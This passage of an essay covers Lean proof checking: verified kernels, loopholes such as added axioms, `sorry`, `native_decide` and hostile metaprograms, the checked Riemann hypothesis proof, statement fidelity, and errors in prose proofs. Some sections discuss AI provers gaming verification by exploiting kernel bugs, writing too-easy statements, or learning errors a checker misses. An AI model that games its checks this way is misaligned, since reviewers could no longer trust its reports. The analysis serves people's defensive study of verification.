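Breitner first tried something less ambitious, a checker that would justify each of its own steps. He asked Claude for a version of nanoda with a small LCF-style system for set theory inside it. Whenever the checker concluded that an expression *e* had type *t*, it also had to prove in set theory that the set for *e* belonged to the set for *t*. Every proof it accepted would then have come with a second proof in a simpler logic, though this would have shown nothing about the checker in general. After a few weeks it could handle a good part of Mathlib, but Breitner gave it up because the extra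 bookkeeping made it too slow.

The attempt also produced a tool that builds Lean's inductive types from a handful of basic ones and proves that the results obey the expected rules. This is close to the work that Paulson says Lean's designers avoided. The tool catches both false proofs that exploited the kernel's stored answers.

The project produced a kernel called con-leche. Claude wrote the program and its consistency proof, with Breitner supervising closely. Since everything con-leche accepts has a set-theoretic model, it can't accept a proof of `False`. A missing check like the one in the Collatz case would have left a gap in the consistency proof.

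The theorem doesn't guarantee that con-leche accepts every correct proof. A kernel that rejected everything would also be consistent, so con-leche's usefulness has to be shown by using it. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, executing 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could make con-leche accept a false proof, but Rust's are unlikely to have the same bug, so running both kernels gives good protection.

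Both kernels rely on the consistency of the set theory used in the model, the hardware, and whichever program checked their correctness proofs. For con-leche, that program was the official Lean kernel, which had several known bugs that same summer. The circularity is limited, because a kernel bug matters to con-leche only if the consistency proof uses it, and the bugs described above required deliberately constructed input. Anyone still worried can recheck the consistency proof with another kernel.

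Since October 2026, Lean has come with four other proof checkers: con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean. The command `lake check --paranoid` runs all four on a project along with the official kernel. De Moura expects lean4lean to have its own complete verification within a few months. Lean4lean closely follows the official kernel's code, so a proof about one would also be informative about the other.

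### False proofs without a kernel bug

A Lean project can build successfully without proving what it appears to prove, even if the kernel has no bugs. The table lists the main ways this can happen, except misleading statements and definitions, which the next section covers.

| Loophole | How it works | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished proof | The word `sorry` takes the place of a missing proof | A warning when the project builds, and the axiom report |
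| Added axiom | The writer declares the desired result, or something that implies it, as an axiom | The axiom report |
| Compiled evaluation | The tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts its answer without a proof | The axiom report |
| Skipped check | A debugging option stores a theorem without sending it to the kernel | Rechecking the stored proof |
| Hostile metaprogram | Code in the project interferes with Lean while it runs | Rechecking an exported copy in a separate process |

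The command `#print axioms` produces the axiom report, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms, which state that equivalent propositions are equal, that the axiom of choice holds, and that related objects become equal when a construction merges them. Lean records `sorry` as a dependence on a special axiom, so that axiom appears in the report for every theorem that uses an unfinished lemma.

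Compiled evaluation is the least obvious of these loopholes, because it has a legitimate use. Compiled code does long calculations much faster than the kernel, but relying on it adds the compiler to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security firm Trail of Bits, shows the danger with a few lines of Lean that seem to prove the theorem. A function for cutting up text gave one answer according to its logical definition and another when compiled, and the two answers together made a contradiction. The kernel worked correctly, and the axiom report listed an extra axiom from `native_decide`.

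No single test covers every case in the table. In *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a pseudonymous set of demonstrations, Sonny ran several checks on three small files that seemed to prove 2 + 2 = 5. For the file that skipped the kernel, the axiom report listed nothing suspicious, but the official kernel rejected the theorem when run separately on the stored proof. The same kernel check accepted the files with an added axiom or a `sorry`, because their steps do follow from the axioms, but the axiom report showed the problem. Nanoda rejected all three files. It refused the added axiom and the `sorry` because Sonny had configured it to permit only the three standard axioms, and it stopped with an error while rechecking the theorem that had skipped the kernel.

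The axiom report is unreliable if the project contains a hostile metaprogram, which runs in the same process and can tamper with the results. To avoid this, one can export the proof as a plain list of declarations and give it to a checker that runs elsewhere and executes no code from the project. Compiling the project is still a risk to the person doing it, so Lean's newer checking command works inside a sandbox, which keeps the code from reaching the rest of the computer.

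### Do AI systems exploit these loopholes?

These precautions used to matter little, because people who formalized mathematics had no reason to exploit bugs in their own software. Now AI systems write most of the large proofs. A system might find a kernel bug more easily than it could prove a hard theorem, and training it to get proofs accepted would reward both equally.

De Moura's *Who Watches the Provers?* reported no case of this in March 2026. In December, after the summer's bug hunt, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" that made an agent look sneaky.

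Breitner's report is more informative because by December models had shown that they could find such bugs on request. Both reports describe only what individuals observed, however, and a successful exploit could go unnoticed if nobody rechecked the proof with other kernels. Rechecking a proof takes much less effort than writing it, so there is little reason to rely on models not to exploit these bugs.

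### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of these tools came on 20 November 2026, when the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, and it has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge released only a four-page note and the Lean source code, so mathematicians had no informal proof to read.

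Eight days earlier, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, had set out four questions to ask about any such release. The Lean and Mathlib communities used them as their criteria: the formal statement must be the right one, the code must compile, it must prove that statement, and the proof must be valid.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded the checks he ran at MIT on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and the main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. The copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, so nobody had altered the definition of the Riemann hypothesis or anything it relies on. The exported proof was 61.6 GB, which illustrates the burden Paulson complains about, but people elsewhere could use it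 to recheck the proof without running any of the 17 million lines of code behind it.

Nanoda accepted the export after almost 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche accepted nearly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads. In a separate mode, it confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library matched a statement that others had prepared using only Mathlib.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined to check the proof because it contained a kind of inductive type they did not support. A newer version of con-leche supported that type. Neither program had found an error in the proof, and declining was safe because it avoided accepting a proof they couldn't handle.

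The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers had accepted it, and comparator had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement.

Claude helped write both the proof and con-leche, one of the main programs that checked it. This would be a problem if people trusted con-leche because of its author, but they can rely on its consistency proof and on the results from kernels written by others. The remaining criterion is that Mathlib's definition expresses the Riemann hypothesis, and for this the communities relied on experts in Lean and number theory who had read the definition.

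## Does the checked statement say what we think it says?

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. This match in meaning is called statement fidelity. Someone who understands both the formal language and ordinary mathematical language has to judge it, as experts did when they read Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, describes statement fidelity as the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

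The lecture treats translating a statement and finding its proof as separate tasks. The kernel rejects a faulty proof, but it accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement without warning. Even with comparator, someone has to read the file containing the statement to be proved.

### Statements that are false or too easy

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. On Xena, Buzzard gives a Lean version that amounts to this:

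```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is false, although it looks right and Lean compiles it. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 and *n* = 3 give a counterexample. Adding the hypotheses that *a*, *b* and *c* are positive fixes this.

Models make similar mistakes with word problems. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem that asks for the lowest price of at least 550 donuts, sold only in dozens at $7.49 each. The answer is $344.54, for 46 dozen. One translation model used the same variable for the number of donuts and the number of dozens. Its formal statement has a type error and also charges $7.49 per donut instead of per dozen. The 552 donuts would then cost $4,134.48, so the claim that the minimum is $344.54 is false.

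Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are harder to notice than mistakes that make it false, because anyone who tries to prove a false statement will get stuck and may then find the mistake.

A perfect number is the sum of its divisors other than itself, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Whether an odd one exists occupied mathematicians for centuries. Suppose someone formalizes the claim that there are none, but forgets to leave the number itself out of the sum:

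```lean
def NoOddPerfect : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 1 < n → (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n → ¬ Odd n
```

Every *n* greater than 1 is divisible by 1 and *n*, so its divisors add up to at least *n* + 1. No number satisfies both hypotheses, so the statement is true whatever its conclusion. A student could prove it in a few lines, and the kernel would accept the proof.

The same hypotheses also imply that *n* is odd and that 0 = 1. If a prover can derive something absurd like 0 = 1 from the hypotheses alone, they contradict each other. Finding an example that satisfies all the hypotheses shows that they are consistent, and with the correct definition, *n* = 6 would be such an example. When Wu and colleagues filtered their training data, they asked a language model to look for such contradictions and for oversimplified statements.

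Lean's conventions can also make a theorem too easy. A Lean function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib sets *x*/0 equal to 0. This makes *x* = 0 a solution of 1/*x* = 0 in Lean, although the equation has no real solution on paper. If a problem asks for a number with a property involving division, and the formal version doesn't exclude 0 from the denominator, a one-line proof may satisfy the formal version without solving the original problem.

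### How many definitions does a reader have to check?

The examples so far fit on two lines. A formal statement also depends on every definition it mentions, and on the definitions behind those.

Sometimes the dependence is harmless. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick.

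The Hodge conjecture is much harder to state. It concerns which features of certain geometric spaces come from polynomial equations. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement, submitted to a collection of formal conjectures that Google DeepMind maintains. The statement alone, without any proof of the conjecture, rests on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. A reader has to understand that code to know whether the statement is the Hodge conjecture.

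Another of Buzzard's examples is the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them as several infinite families plus 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. In November 2026 the startup Axiom Math announced a Lean proof. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. The reader can skip most of these lines because the kernel has checked them, but about 5,600 hold the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. These include definitions of most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't yet define. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the 5,600 lines carefully.

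Reviewers should have less to check as Mathlib grows, because they need to check each definition only once. In *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, de Moura estimates that Mathlib needs fewer than 1,000 more definitions to cover all of modern research mathematics.

### Is a proof evidence that the statement is right?

Buzzard writes that by far the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This argument has some force, although it sounds circular.

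Suppose the definition of one sporadic group contains an error and describes some other group. The real group is still finite and simple, but it no longer appears on the list. The formal theorem, that every finite simple group is on the list, would then be false, so it would have no proof. A proof of the theorem therefore rules out any error that removes a group from the list. The formulas for the sporadic groups are so intricate that most random errors in them would probably remove a group.

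An error that adds groups to the list, by contrast, leaves the theorem true and makes it easier to prove. In the worst case, a faulty definition fits every finite simple group, and the theorem reduces to "every finite simple group is a finite simple group". Also proving that every group on the list is simple would catch some additions, but not this worst case. A person has to read the definitions to rule it out, though looking for such an obvious cheat takes much less work than checking every formula.

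Suppose that out of 100 formal statements, 60 are faithful, 30 are false because of a slip, and 10 are too easy. A prover proves half of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and all of the easy ones. Of the 40 proved statements, 30 are faithful and 10 are too easy, so the faithful share has risen from 60% to 75%, but the share that are too easy has also risen, from 10% to 25%. A proof is therefore good evidence that a statement is faithful only if there is some other reason to think it isn't too easy. This matters most when one AI system writes both the statement and the proof, since writing an easy statement is the simplest way for it to succeed.

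Konstantin Kakaes reports in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that independent experts are satisfied with Axiom's formalizations, which is some further evidence on the classification. The report is compatible with Buzzard's remark a day later, because an expert can be satisfied with a project without having checked every definition of a sporadic group.

### The OpenAI release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and that the repository contains Lean formalizations of "many of the proofs", with more to come.

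Estimates of how much of the release has Lean code or proofs vary. Buzzard puts the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%, or about 325 papers, but he also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. Leech and colleagues found complete Lean certificates for 42%, and Quanta Magazine gives about a third of the results. Much of the disagreement may come from counting different units. The release groups its papers into families, and a catalogue of part of it, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 73 papers in 40 families for theoretical computer science and marks Lean code by family. The estimates also have different dates, and a paper with "some Lean code" need not have a complete formal proof.

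In around 38 of Buzzard's 290 cases, or 13%, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right. He stresses that OpenAI claimed only that the code goes with the paper, and he suspects that the company published before some formalizations were complete. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

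For the other 250 or so, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the one in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed any matches. A month later Buzzard reported that he had no answers to his questions about many of the papers, although he had no reason to expect bad news.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. According to the repository's notes, "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and a kernel would have caught a wrong sign. But more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so a single error would probably have turned up among them even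 if formalization made no difference. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. The fact that a kernel has checked their proofs is better evidence.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to treating these problems as solved on the day of release. He writes that the implicit reasoning is that a result is true as long as the article's statement matches the one in Lean. He believes theorems that people have verified in Lean, but he regards this belief as close to an appeal to authority. That seems fair for most readers, who can't compare the statements themselves and must rely on someone who can.

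### How often are formal statements wrong?

Researchers have measured this mainly on benchmarks, sets of problems that come with formal statements for AI provers to prove. *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConsistencyCheck, a collection of 859 formal statements that experts compared with the original problems. The experts found errors in 16.4% of the human-written statements in miniF2F, which covers high-school competition problems, and in 38.5% of those in ProofNet, which covers undergraduate textbooks.

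These rates may be too low. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that about 40% of miniF2F's formal statements contain errors and that most of its problems are simpler than the originals. In *Fyan*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2026) rechecked 300 items from ConsistencyCheck, half of which the experts had judged faithful. They reclassified 56 of those 150 as unfaithful, and none of the other 150 as faithful. Evidently even experts looking for mismatches miss many, or disagree about what counts as one.

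Models did worse in the tests from 2024 and 2025. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) includes 3,752 model translations with human labels, of which 1,142 (30%) match the original. Wu and colleagues' best model scored 40.5% on one benchmark and 26.7% on another, which they described as the best results so far. However, their automatic test rejects some correct translations.

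Models improved quickly in 2026. Kakaes reports that a May paper from Meta, which claimed to formalize 26 textbooks, was "riddled with errors", whereas experts concluded that Anthropic's September formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem had worked. These verdicts are on whole projects, so we can't derive an error rate from them. In a large project, thousands of later proofs use the definitions, so a wrong definition is likely to make some of those proofs fail. Benchmark statements lack this safeguard.

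### What automatic tests can miss

Researchers often check whether a new formal statement is equivalent to a reference statement written by an expert. Wu and colleagues use a test called BEq, which tries to derive the new statement from the reference and the reference from the new statement. It permits only one tactic, `exact?`, which searches the library for a result that finishes the proof directly.

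The restriction is necessary because any two theorems are logically equivalent. Someone who can prove both can derive each one without using the other. A strong enough prover could therefore show that 2 + 2 = 4 is equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Wu and colleagues also require the derivation to use the statement it starts from, which excludes the most blatant cases.

A weak prover misses many real equivalences. Definitions also cause problems, because if two files each declare their own type of graph, Lean treats the types as different even when the declarations match word for word. Zhao and colleagues found that this affects many reference statements in FormalTCS, a benchmark of 143 theorems from theoretical computer science. The best published score there under BEq⁺, a variant of the test, was 11.2%, from Claude Opus 5 with eight attempts per theorem. This low score reflects the limits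 of the test as well as those of the model. The approach also needs a correct reference statement, which a new theorem doesn't have.

Back-translation needs no reference. A model translates the formal statement back into ordinary language, and a program compares the result with the original. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (2024) compares the two texts by turning each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar the lists are. This can expose a change in meaning that a proof of equivalence would miss, but an error in translating back can make a good formalization look bad. Back-translation can also hide an error in the formalization. The false version of Fermat's theorem translates back as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not *cⁿ*", which looks correct to a reader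 who assumes the natural numbers start at 1.

The most direct method is to show a model the informal and formal statements and ask whether they mean the same thing. The best judge that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 was right 85.8% of the time. They consider this reliable enough for comparing translation systems, where the gaps between systems are larger than the noise. But the judge is wrong about one time in seven, so it can't settle whether a particular formal theorem says what was intended.

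Zhao and colleagues tried to improve on this with a more structured audit. Before seeing any Lean code, a model breaks the original statement into objects, hypotheses and claims, with a quotation for each. A program divides the formal statement in the same way. The model then pairs the parts, and the program grades the formal statement by its worst pair. If the original assumes that *x* is greater than 0 and less than 1, but the formal version assumes only *x* > 0, then *x* < 1 has no match and the program reports it as missing.

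By the corrected labels, 206 of the 300 statements were unfaithful. A model asked directly missed 75 of them, and the audit, using the same model, missed 46, or more than a fifth. Of the 39 audit flags that the old labels counted as false alarms, compared with 8 for the direct question, 29 were real errors by the new labels. The team that built the audit also did the relabelling, so an independent check would be useful.

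Zhao and colleagues worry most about these misses because no later step detects them. A false alarm adds one more round of translation. After a miss, the system proves the wrong statement, other theorems import it, and every proof that builds on it proves something that isn't in the source.

Some differences between a formal theorem and the original are harmless. The formal theorem may assume less or conclude more, since the original then follows from it. The audit can accept such a change if the prover supplies a bridge, a Lean proof that the altered statement implies a more literal version. The kernel checks the bridge like any other proof. It still takes judgement to decide whether the literal version means what the source means, because the kernel can't compare a formal statement with an English sentence.

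## Why can a prose proof fail when every step looks right?

A prose proof can fail even when every step looks right because its readers usually check something weaker than validity. If every premise in a prose proof were stated and every step were valid, the whole proof would be valid, just as in Lean.

Readers of ordinary mathematics seldom see all the premises. They can accept an invalid step because it seems to follow from what they remember of the earlier pages and what they already believe about the subject.

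Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* that unless a proof is divided into self-contained units, a reader has to keep the whole argument in mind and follow long chains of dependent steps, which gets harder as the proof gets longer.

### Errors that look like valid steps

A reader can fill a gap with a false belief. Take this argument:

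> Multiply the first few primes together and add 1. None of those primes divides the result, so the result is prime.

Multiplying the first few primes together and adding 1 does not always give a prime. The first five numbers made this way are 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime, but the sixth is 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The argument that every such number is prime is a garbled version of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Euclid needed only the weaker conclusion that the result is divisible by some prime that was not multiplied.

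Another kind of error comes from using a word in two senses:

> The number 5 is prime. A prime that divides a product divides one of the factors. Since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 5 divides 2 + i or 2 − i.

Here i is the square root of −1. The conclusion is false, because dividing either factor by 5 gives fractions. The first sentence is true of the ordinary integers, but the factorization belongs to a larger system, the numbers a + bi with a and b integers, where 5 is not prime.

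Authors can also lose a hypothesis between sections. Barkallah and colleagues give the example of a section that opens with "let *S* be a vector space". Every claim in that section can then use *S* without repeating the assumption. This saves space, but someone who turns straight to a theorem may not see what it depends on. Suppose a section on infinite series opens by assuming that all terms are positive, then proves that changing the order of the terms doesn't change the sum. If a later section applies this to 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ..., the result is wrong. The sum is about 0.69 in the usual order, but about 1.04 if two positive terms come before each negative one.

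A prose proof can fail because its author adds a hypothesis partway through and then forgets it. For example, an author might set out to prove that every whole number n above 1 divides 2ⁿ − 2. The middle section begins "let n be prime" and gives a correct argument for that case, but the conclusion goes back to "every n". The claim is false for n = 4, since 2⁴ − 2 = 14 and 4 does not divide 14.

Sometimes an author cites a lemma in a stronger form than anyone proved. By a standard lemma, every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence. Thirty pages after stating it, an author might write, "The sequence is bounded, so by the lemma it converges." The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is bounded and doesn't converge. A reader who sees a citation may not turn back to compare the wording. Barkallah and colleagues show the same kind of slip in a solution to a 2024 Olympiad problem.

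A missing case can be very hard to see, as in a well-known joke proof that all horses are the same colour:

> A group of one horse has a single colour. Suppose every group of n horses has a single colour, and take a group of n + 1. The n horses other than the first share a colour, and so do the n horses other than the last. These two groups overlap, so all n + 1 horses share a colour.

The argument for going from n to n + 1 is correct for every n except 1. With two horses, the two smaller groups contain one horse each and do not overlap. The proof for every larger group depends on this case, so the whole proof fails.

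A published proof can fail because steps that work separately don't always work together. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. In one part of it, he recoloured the map in two operations. Each works on its own, but he overlooked the case where carrying out one prevents the other. Percy Heawood found the mistake 11 years later.

When a prose argument is circular, part of the circle is usually in another text. A student asked to find the limit of (sin x)/x as x approaches 0 may use L'Hôpital's rule, which replaces the top and bottom of the fraction with their derivatives. This gives (cos x)/1, which approaches 1, the correct answer. But the usual proof that the derivative of sin x is cos x relies on the limit of (sin x)/x. The student's work looks right because it doesn't include that proof, which is in a textbook.

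Such a circle could run through several research papers. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) point out that mathematicians sometimes cite published results without checking the proofs, so part of their knowledge rests on testimony.

### Cauchy's theorem on sums of continuous functions

Augustin-Louis Cauchy's 1821 textbook *Cours d'analyse*, which later mathematicians admired for its rigour, contains a theorem that is false when read in the modern way. It states that if the terms of a convergent infinite series are continuous functions, their sum is continuous too. A function is continuous if its value changes only slightly when x changes slightly.

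Hollings (2020), in *19th-century rigour in real analysis*, an Oxford lecture, sets out Cauchy's argument. Let s(x) be the sum of the whole series, sₙ(x) the sum of its first n terms, and rₙ(x) the remainder, so that s(x) = sₙ(x) + rₙ(x). In outline, the proof runs:

> Increase x by an infinitely small amount α. For every n, the change in sₙ(x) is infinitely small. When n is very large, the change in rₙ(x) is negligible. So the change in s(x) is infinitely small.

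The claim about sₙ(x) is correct, because adding finitely many continuous functions gives a continuous function. The claim about rₙ(x) seems to follow from convergence, which means that the remainder becomes as small as we like. But "when n is very large" could mean either of two things:

```
For every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that
    |rₙ(x)| < ε whenever n > N.

For every ε > 0, there is an N such that, for every x,
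    |rₙ(x)| < ε whenever n > N.
```

In the upper version, called pointwise convergence, N can depend on x. The lower version, called uniform convergence, requires a single N that works for every x.

To see why the proof needs uniform convergence, write out the change in s:

s(x + α) − s(x) = [sₙ(x + α) − sₙ(x)] + rₙ(x + α) − rₙ(x)

We can make the bracket small by fixing n and then choosing α small enough for that n. But to make rₙ(x + α) small, we have to choose n large enough for the point x + α, so n depends on α. Each choice depends on the other, and there may be no pair that satisfies both. Under uniform convergence, we can first choose one n that works for all points, and then choose α.

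Hollings gives a simple series for which the proof fails. Its partial sum sₙ(x) is −1 up to x = −1/n, then rises along the straight line nx, and is 1 from x = 1/n onwards. Each partial sum is continuous, but the line gets steeper as n grows. The full series sums to −1 for negative x, 0 at x = 0 and 1 for positive x, so its sum jumps at 0.

For positive x up to 1/n, the remainder is 1 − nx. To bring it below 1/2, n has to be more than 5 at x = 0.1, more than 50 at x = 0.01 and more than 500 at x = 0.001, so no single N works for every positive x.

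In Cauchy's argument at x = 0, with α equal to one millionth and n equal to 1,000, the partial sum changes by only 0.001, but the remainder changes by 0.999. Increasing n to a million reduces the remainder at α to 0, but then the partial sum changes by 1. The two changes always add up to 1, so no choice of n makes both small.

In a formal proof, the order of "for every x" and "there is an N" is part of the statement. A writer who has obtained N for a particular x cannot then claim that the same N works for all x, because the side condition on "for all" introduction forbids it.

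The Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel objected to the theorem in 1826. He wrote that it "admits exceptions", four pages after recommending Cauchy's book to every analyst who aims at rigour. His example was the series

sin x − (1/2) sin 2x + (1/3) sin 3x − ...

Each term is continuous, and the sum is x/2 between −π and π. The sum is therefore close to π/2 just below x = π. At π every term is 0, so the sum is 0, and just above π it is close to −π/2. The same jump occurs at every odd multiple of π.

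According to Hollings, Euler had discussed the series in 1783 and Lacroix had included it in a treatise of 1810, so a counterexample was in print before Cauchy published the theorem. Even after Abel objected, mathematicians did not know which step was wrong. They gradually recognised the need for uniform convergence in the 1840s, in work by Weierstrass, Stokes and Seidel.

Historians still dispute whether Cauchy made a mistake. Hollings notes that Cauchy defined continuity over an interval, never at a single point. If he also thought of convergence over an interval, he may have meant uniform convergence, which would make the theorem true.

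*A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) compares Cauchy's earlier statement with his 1853 version, which requires that the sum of the terms from n up to a larger n′ "always" become infinitely small when both numbers are infinitely large. Cauchy tested a series closely related to Abel's by setting x = 1/n. The remainder came to about 0.62, which is not infinitely small, so he concluded that the series doesn't meet the condition.

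In *Cauchy's infinitesimals, his sum theorem, and foundational paradigms*, Bascelli, Blaszczyk and colleagues (2017) read the word "always" as extending the condition to infinitely small values of x, such as 1/n for an infinitely large n. They argue that modern theories of infinitesimals fit Cauchy's procedure better than definitions with ε and N do. They leave open whether Cauchy changed the theorem in 1853 or only clarified it, but Abraham Robinson, who created one of the modern theories, took a position. *Historical infinitesimalists and modern historiography of infinitesimals* (2022) reports that he read the 1821 version as requiring convergence only at ordinary points, which makes it incorrect, and the 1853 version as correct.

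After two centuries, specialists still disagree about what the theorem's hypothesis was. A reader can't decide whether the step about the remainder is valid until that is settled.

### Why mathematicians leave steps out

Writing out every step would expose many of these errors, but it would also make proofs much harder to read. Fallis (2003) distinguished several kinds of gap in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*, and Hamami quotes and explains them in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*.

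An enthymematic gap occurs when an author doesn't write down the whole argument they have in mind. The proof about even numbers had one because it didn't prove that the sum of two integers is an integer. Hamami explains that such gaps help communication because readers can rebuild the missing steps from common knowledge, which leaves more room for the new ideas.

An untraversed gap is a step that the author has neither written out nor worked through. Someone who proves one of five cases and writes "the others are similar" may never have tried the other four. An inferential gap occurs when the argument the author has in mind is not a proof.

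When an author writes a phrase such as "it is easy to see that", they may know the missing argument, may never have worked it out, or may be relying on a false belief. The reader can't tell which from the page.

It is also unclear what counts as easy. In *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) quotes the mathematician Ralph Boas, who said that you could work out something Bochner called obvious in half an hour, but that something von Neumann called obvious would take a genius three months.

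Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them editors of mathematics journals. Most papers have a single referee, who spends eight to ten hours on average. Referees rarely read line by line. They look for the few places where the main difficulty must lie and study those closely. One referee admitted to checking the first part of a 34-page paper carefully and believing the second because it was plausible.

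This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it leaves errors in steps that both author and referee feel sure of. Referees seldom find an outright mistake. More often they can't see how the author got from one line to the next. Usually the author can explain, and one referee wrote in a second report that he or she no longer knew why the step had seemed doubtful. Sometimes the author can't explain the step. Nick Katz attended Andrew Wiles's lectures on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw, and found it only later, when he was refereeing the proof and emailing Wiles questions.

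Careful, competent mathematicians sometimes accept an argument that is not a proof. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, argues that they can still be justified in believing the result, so justification in mathematics can't always require a genuine proof. On this view, a reader who has checked a prose proof well has good but fallible grounds for believing the theorem.

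### How small error rates add up

Suppose a writer gets 1% of steps wrong, and a checker never rejects a correct step but misses 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 steps, 990 are correct and 10 are wrong. The checker accepts the 990 and one of the wrong ones. An accepted step is therefore correct with probability 990/991, or about 99.9%.

For a proof with k steps, all of which pass, the probability that it contains at least one wrong step is

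1 − (990/991)ᵏ

The chance that an accepted proof contains an error is about 18% for 200 steps and 87% for 2,000. For example, of 1,000 proofs with 200 steps each, about 134 have no wrong steps. The checker accepts about 164, so about 30 of the accepted proofs contain an error.

The checker would have to improve a great deal to make long proofs safe. To bring the risk for a 2,000-step proof below 1%, it could miss only about one in every 2,000 wrong steps. If it misses none, as a soundness theorem guarantees, the risk is zero at any length.

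The calculation assumes that whether a step is wrong, and whether the checker misses the error, doesn't depend on what happens at other steps. This assumption fails when the writer and checker share a false belief. Suppose one proof in ten is on a topic they both misunderstand, and the checker misses every error in those proofs but catches every error in the rest. It still misses 10% of wrong steps on average. But of 1,000 proofs with 200 steps each, it accepts all 100 on the misunderstood topic, about 87 of which contain errors, along with about 121 correct proofs on other topics. The share of accepted proofs with an error rises from 18% to 39%. With 2,000 steps per proof, almost every accepted proof contains an error.

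Blind spots also reduce the value of a second opinion. If a second checker also had a 10% miss rate, but its misses were independent of the first one's, the risk for 200 steps would fall from 18% to about 2%, whereas a checker with the same blind spots would leave the risk unchanged. Before mathematicians understood uniform convergence, several readers could easily have accepted Cauchy's step about the remainder because they shared the same blind spot.

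Training a writer to satisfy the checker is worse still, because the training rewards any wrong step that the checker misses. In the extreme case, the writer still gets 1% of steps wrong but makes only errors that the checker can't detect. Every proof then passes, and 87% of the 200-step proofs contain an error. The 10% miss rate, measured before training, would not reflect this change. This directly concerns process supervision, which uses a step verifier's labels as rewards.

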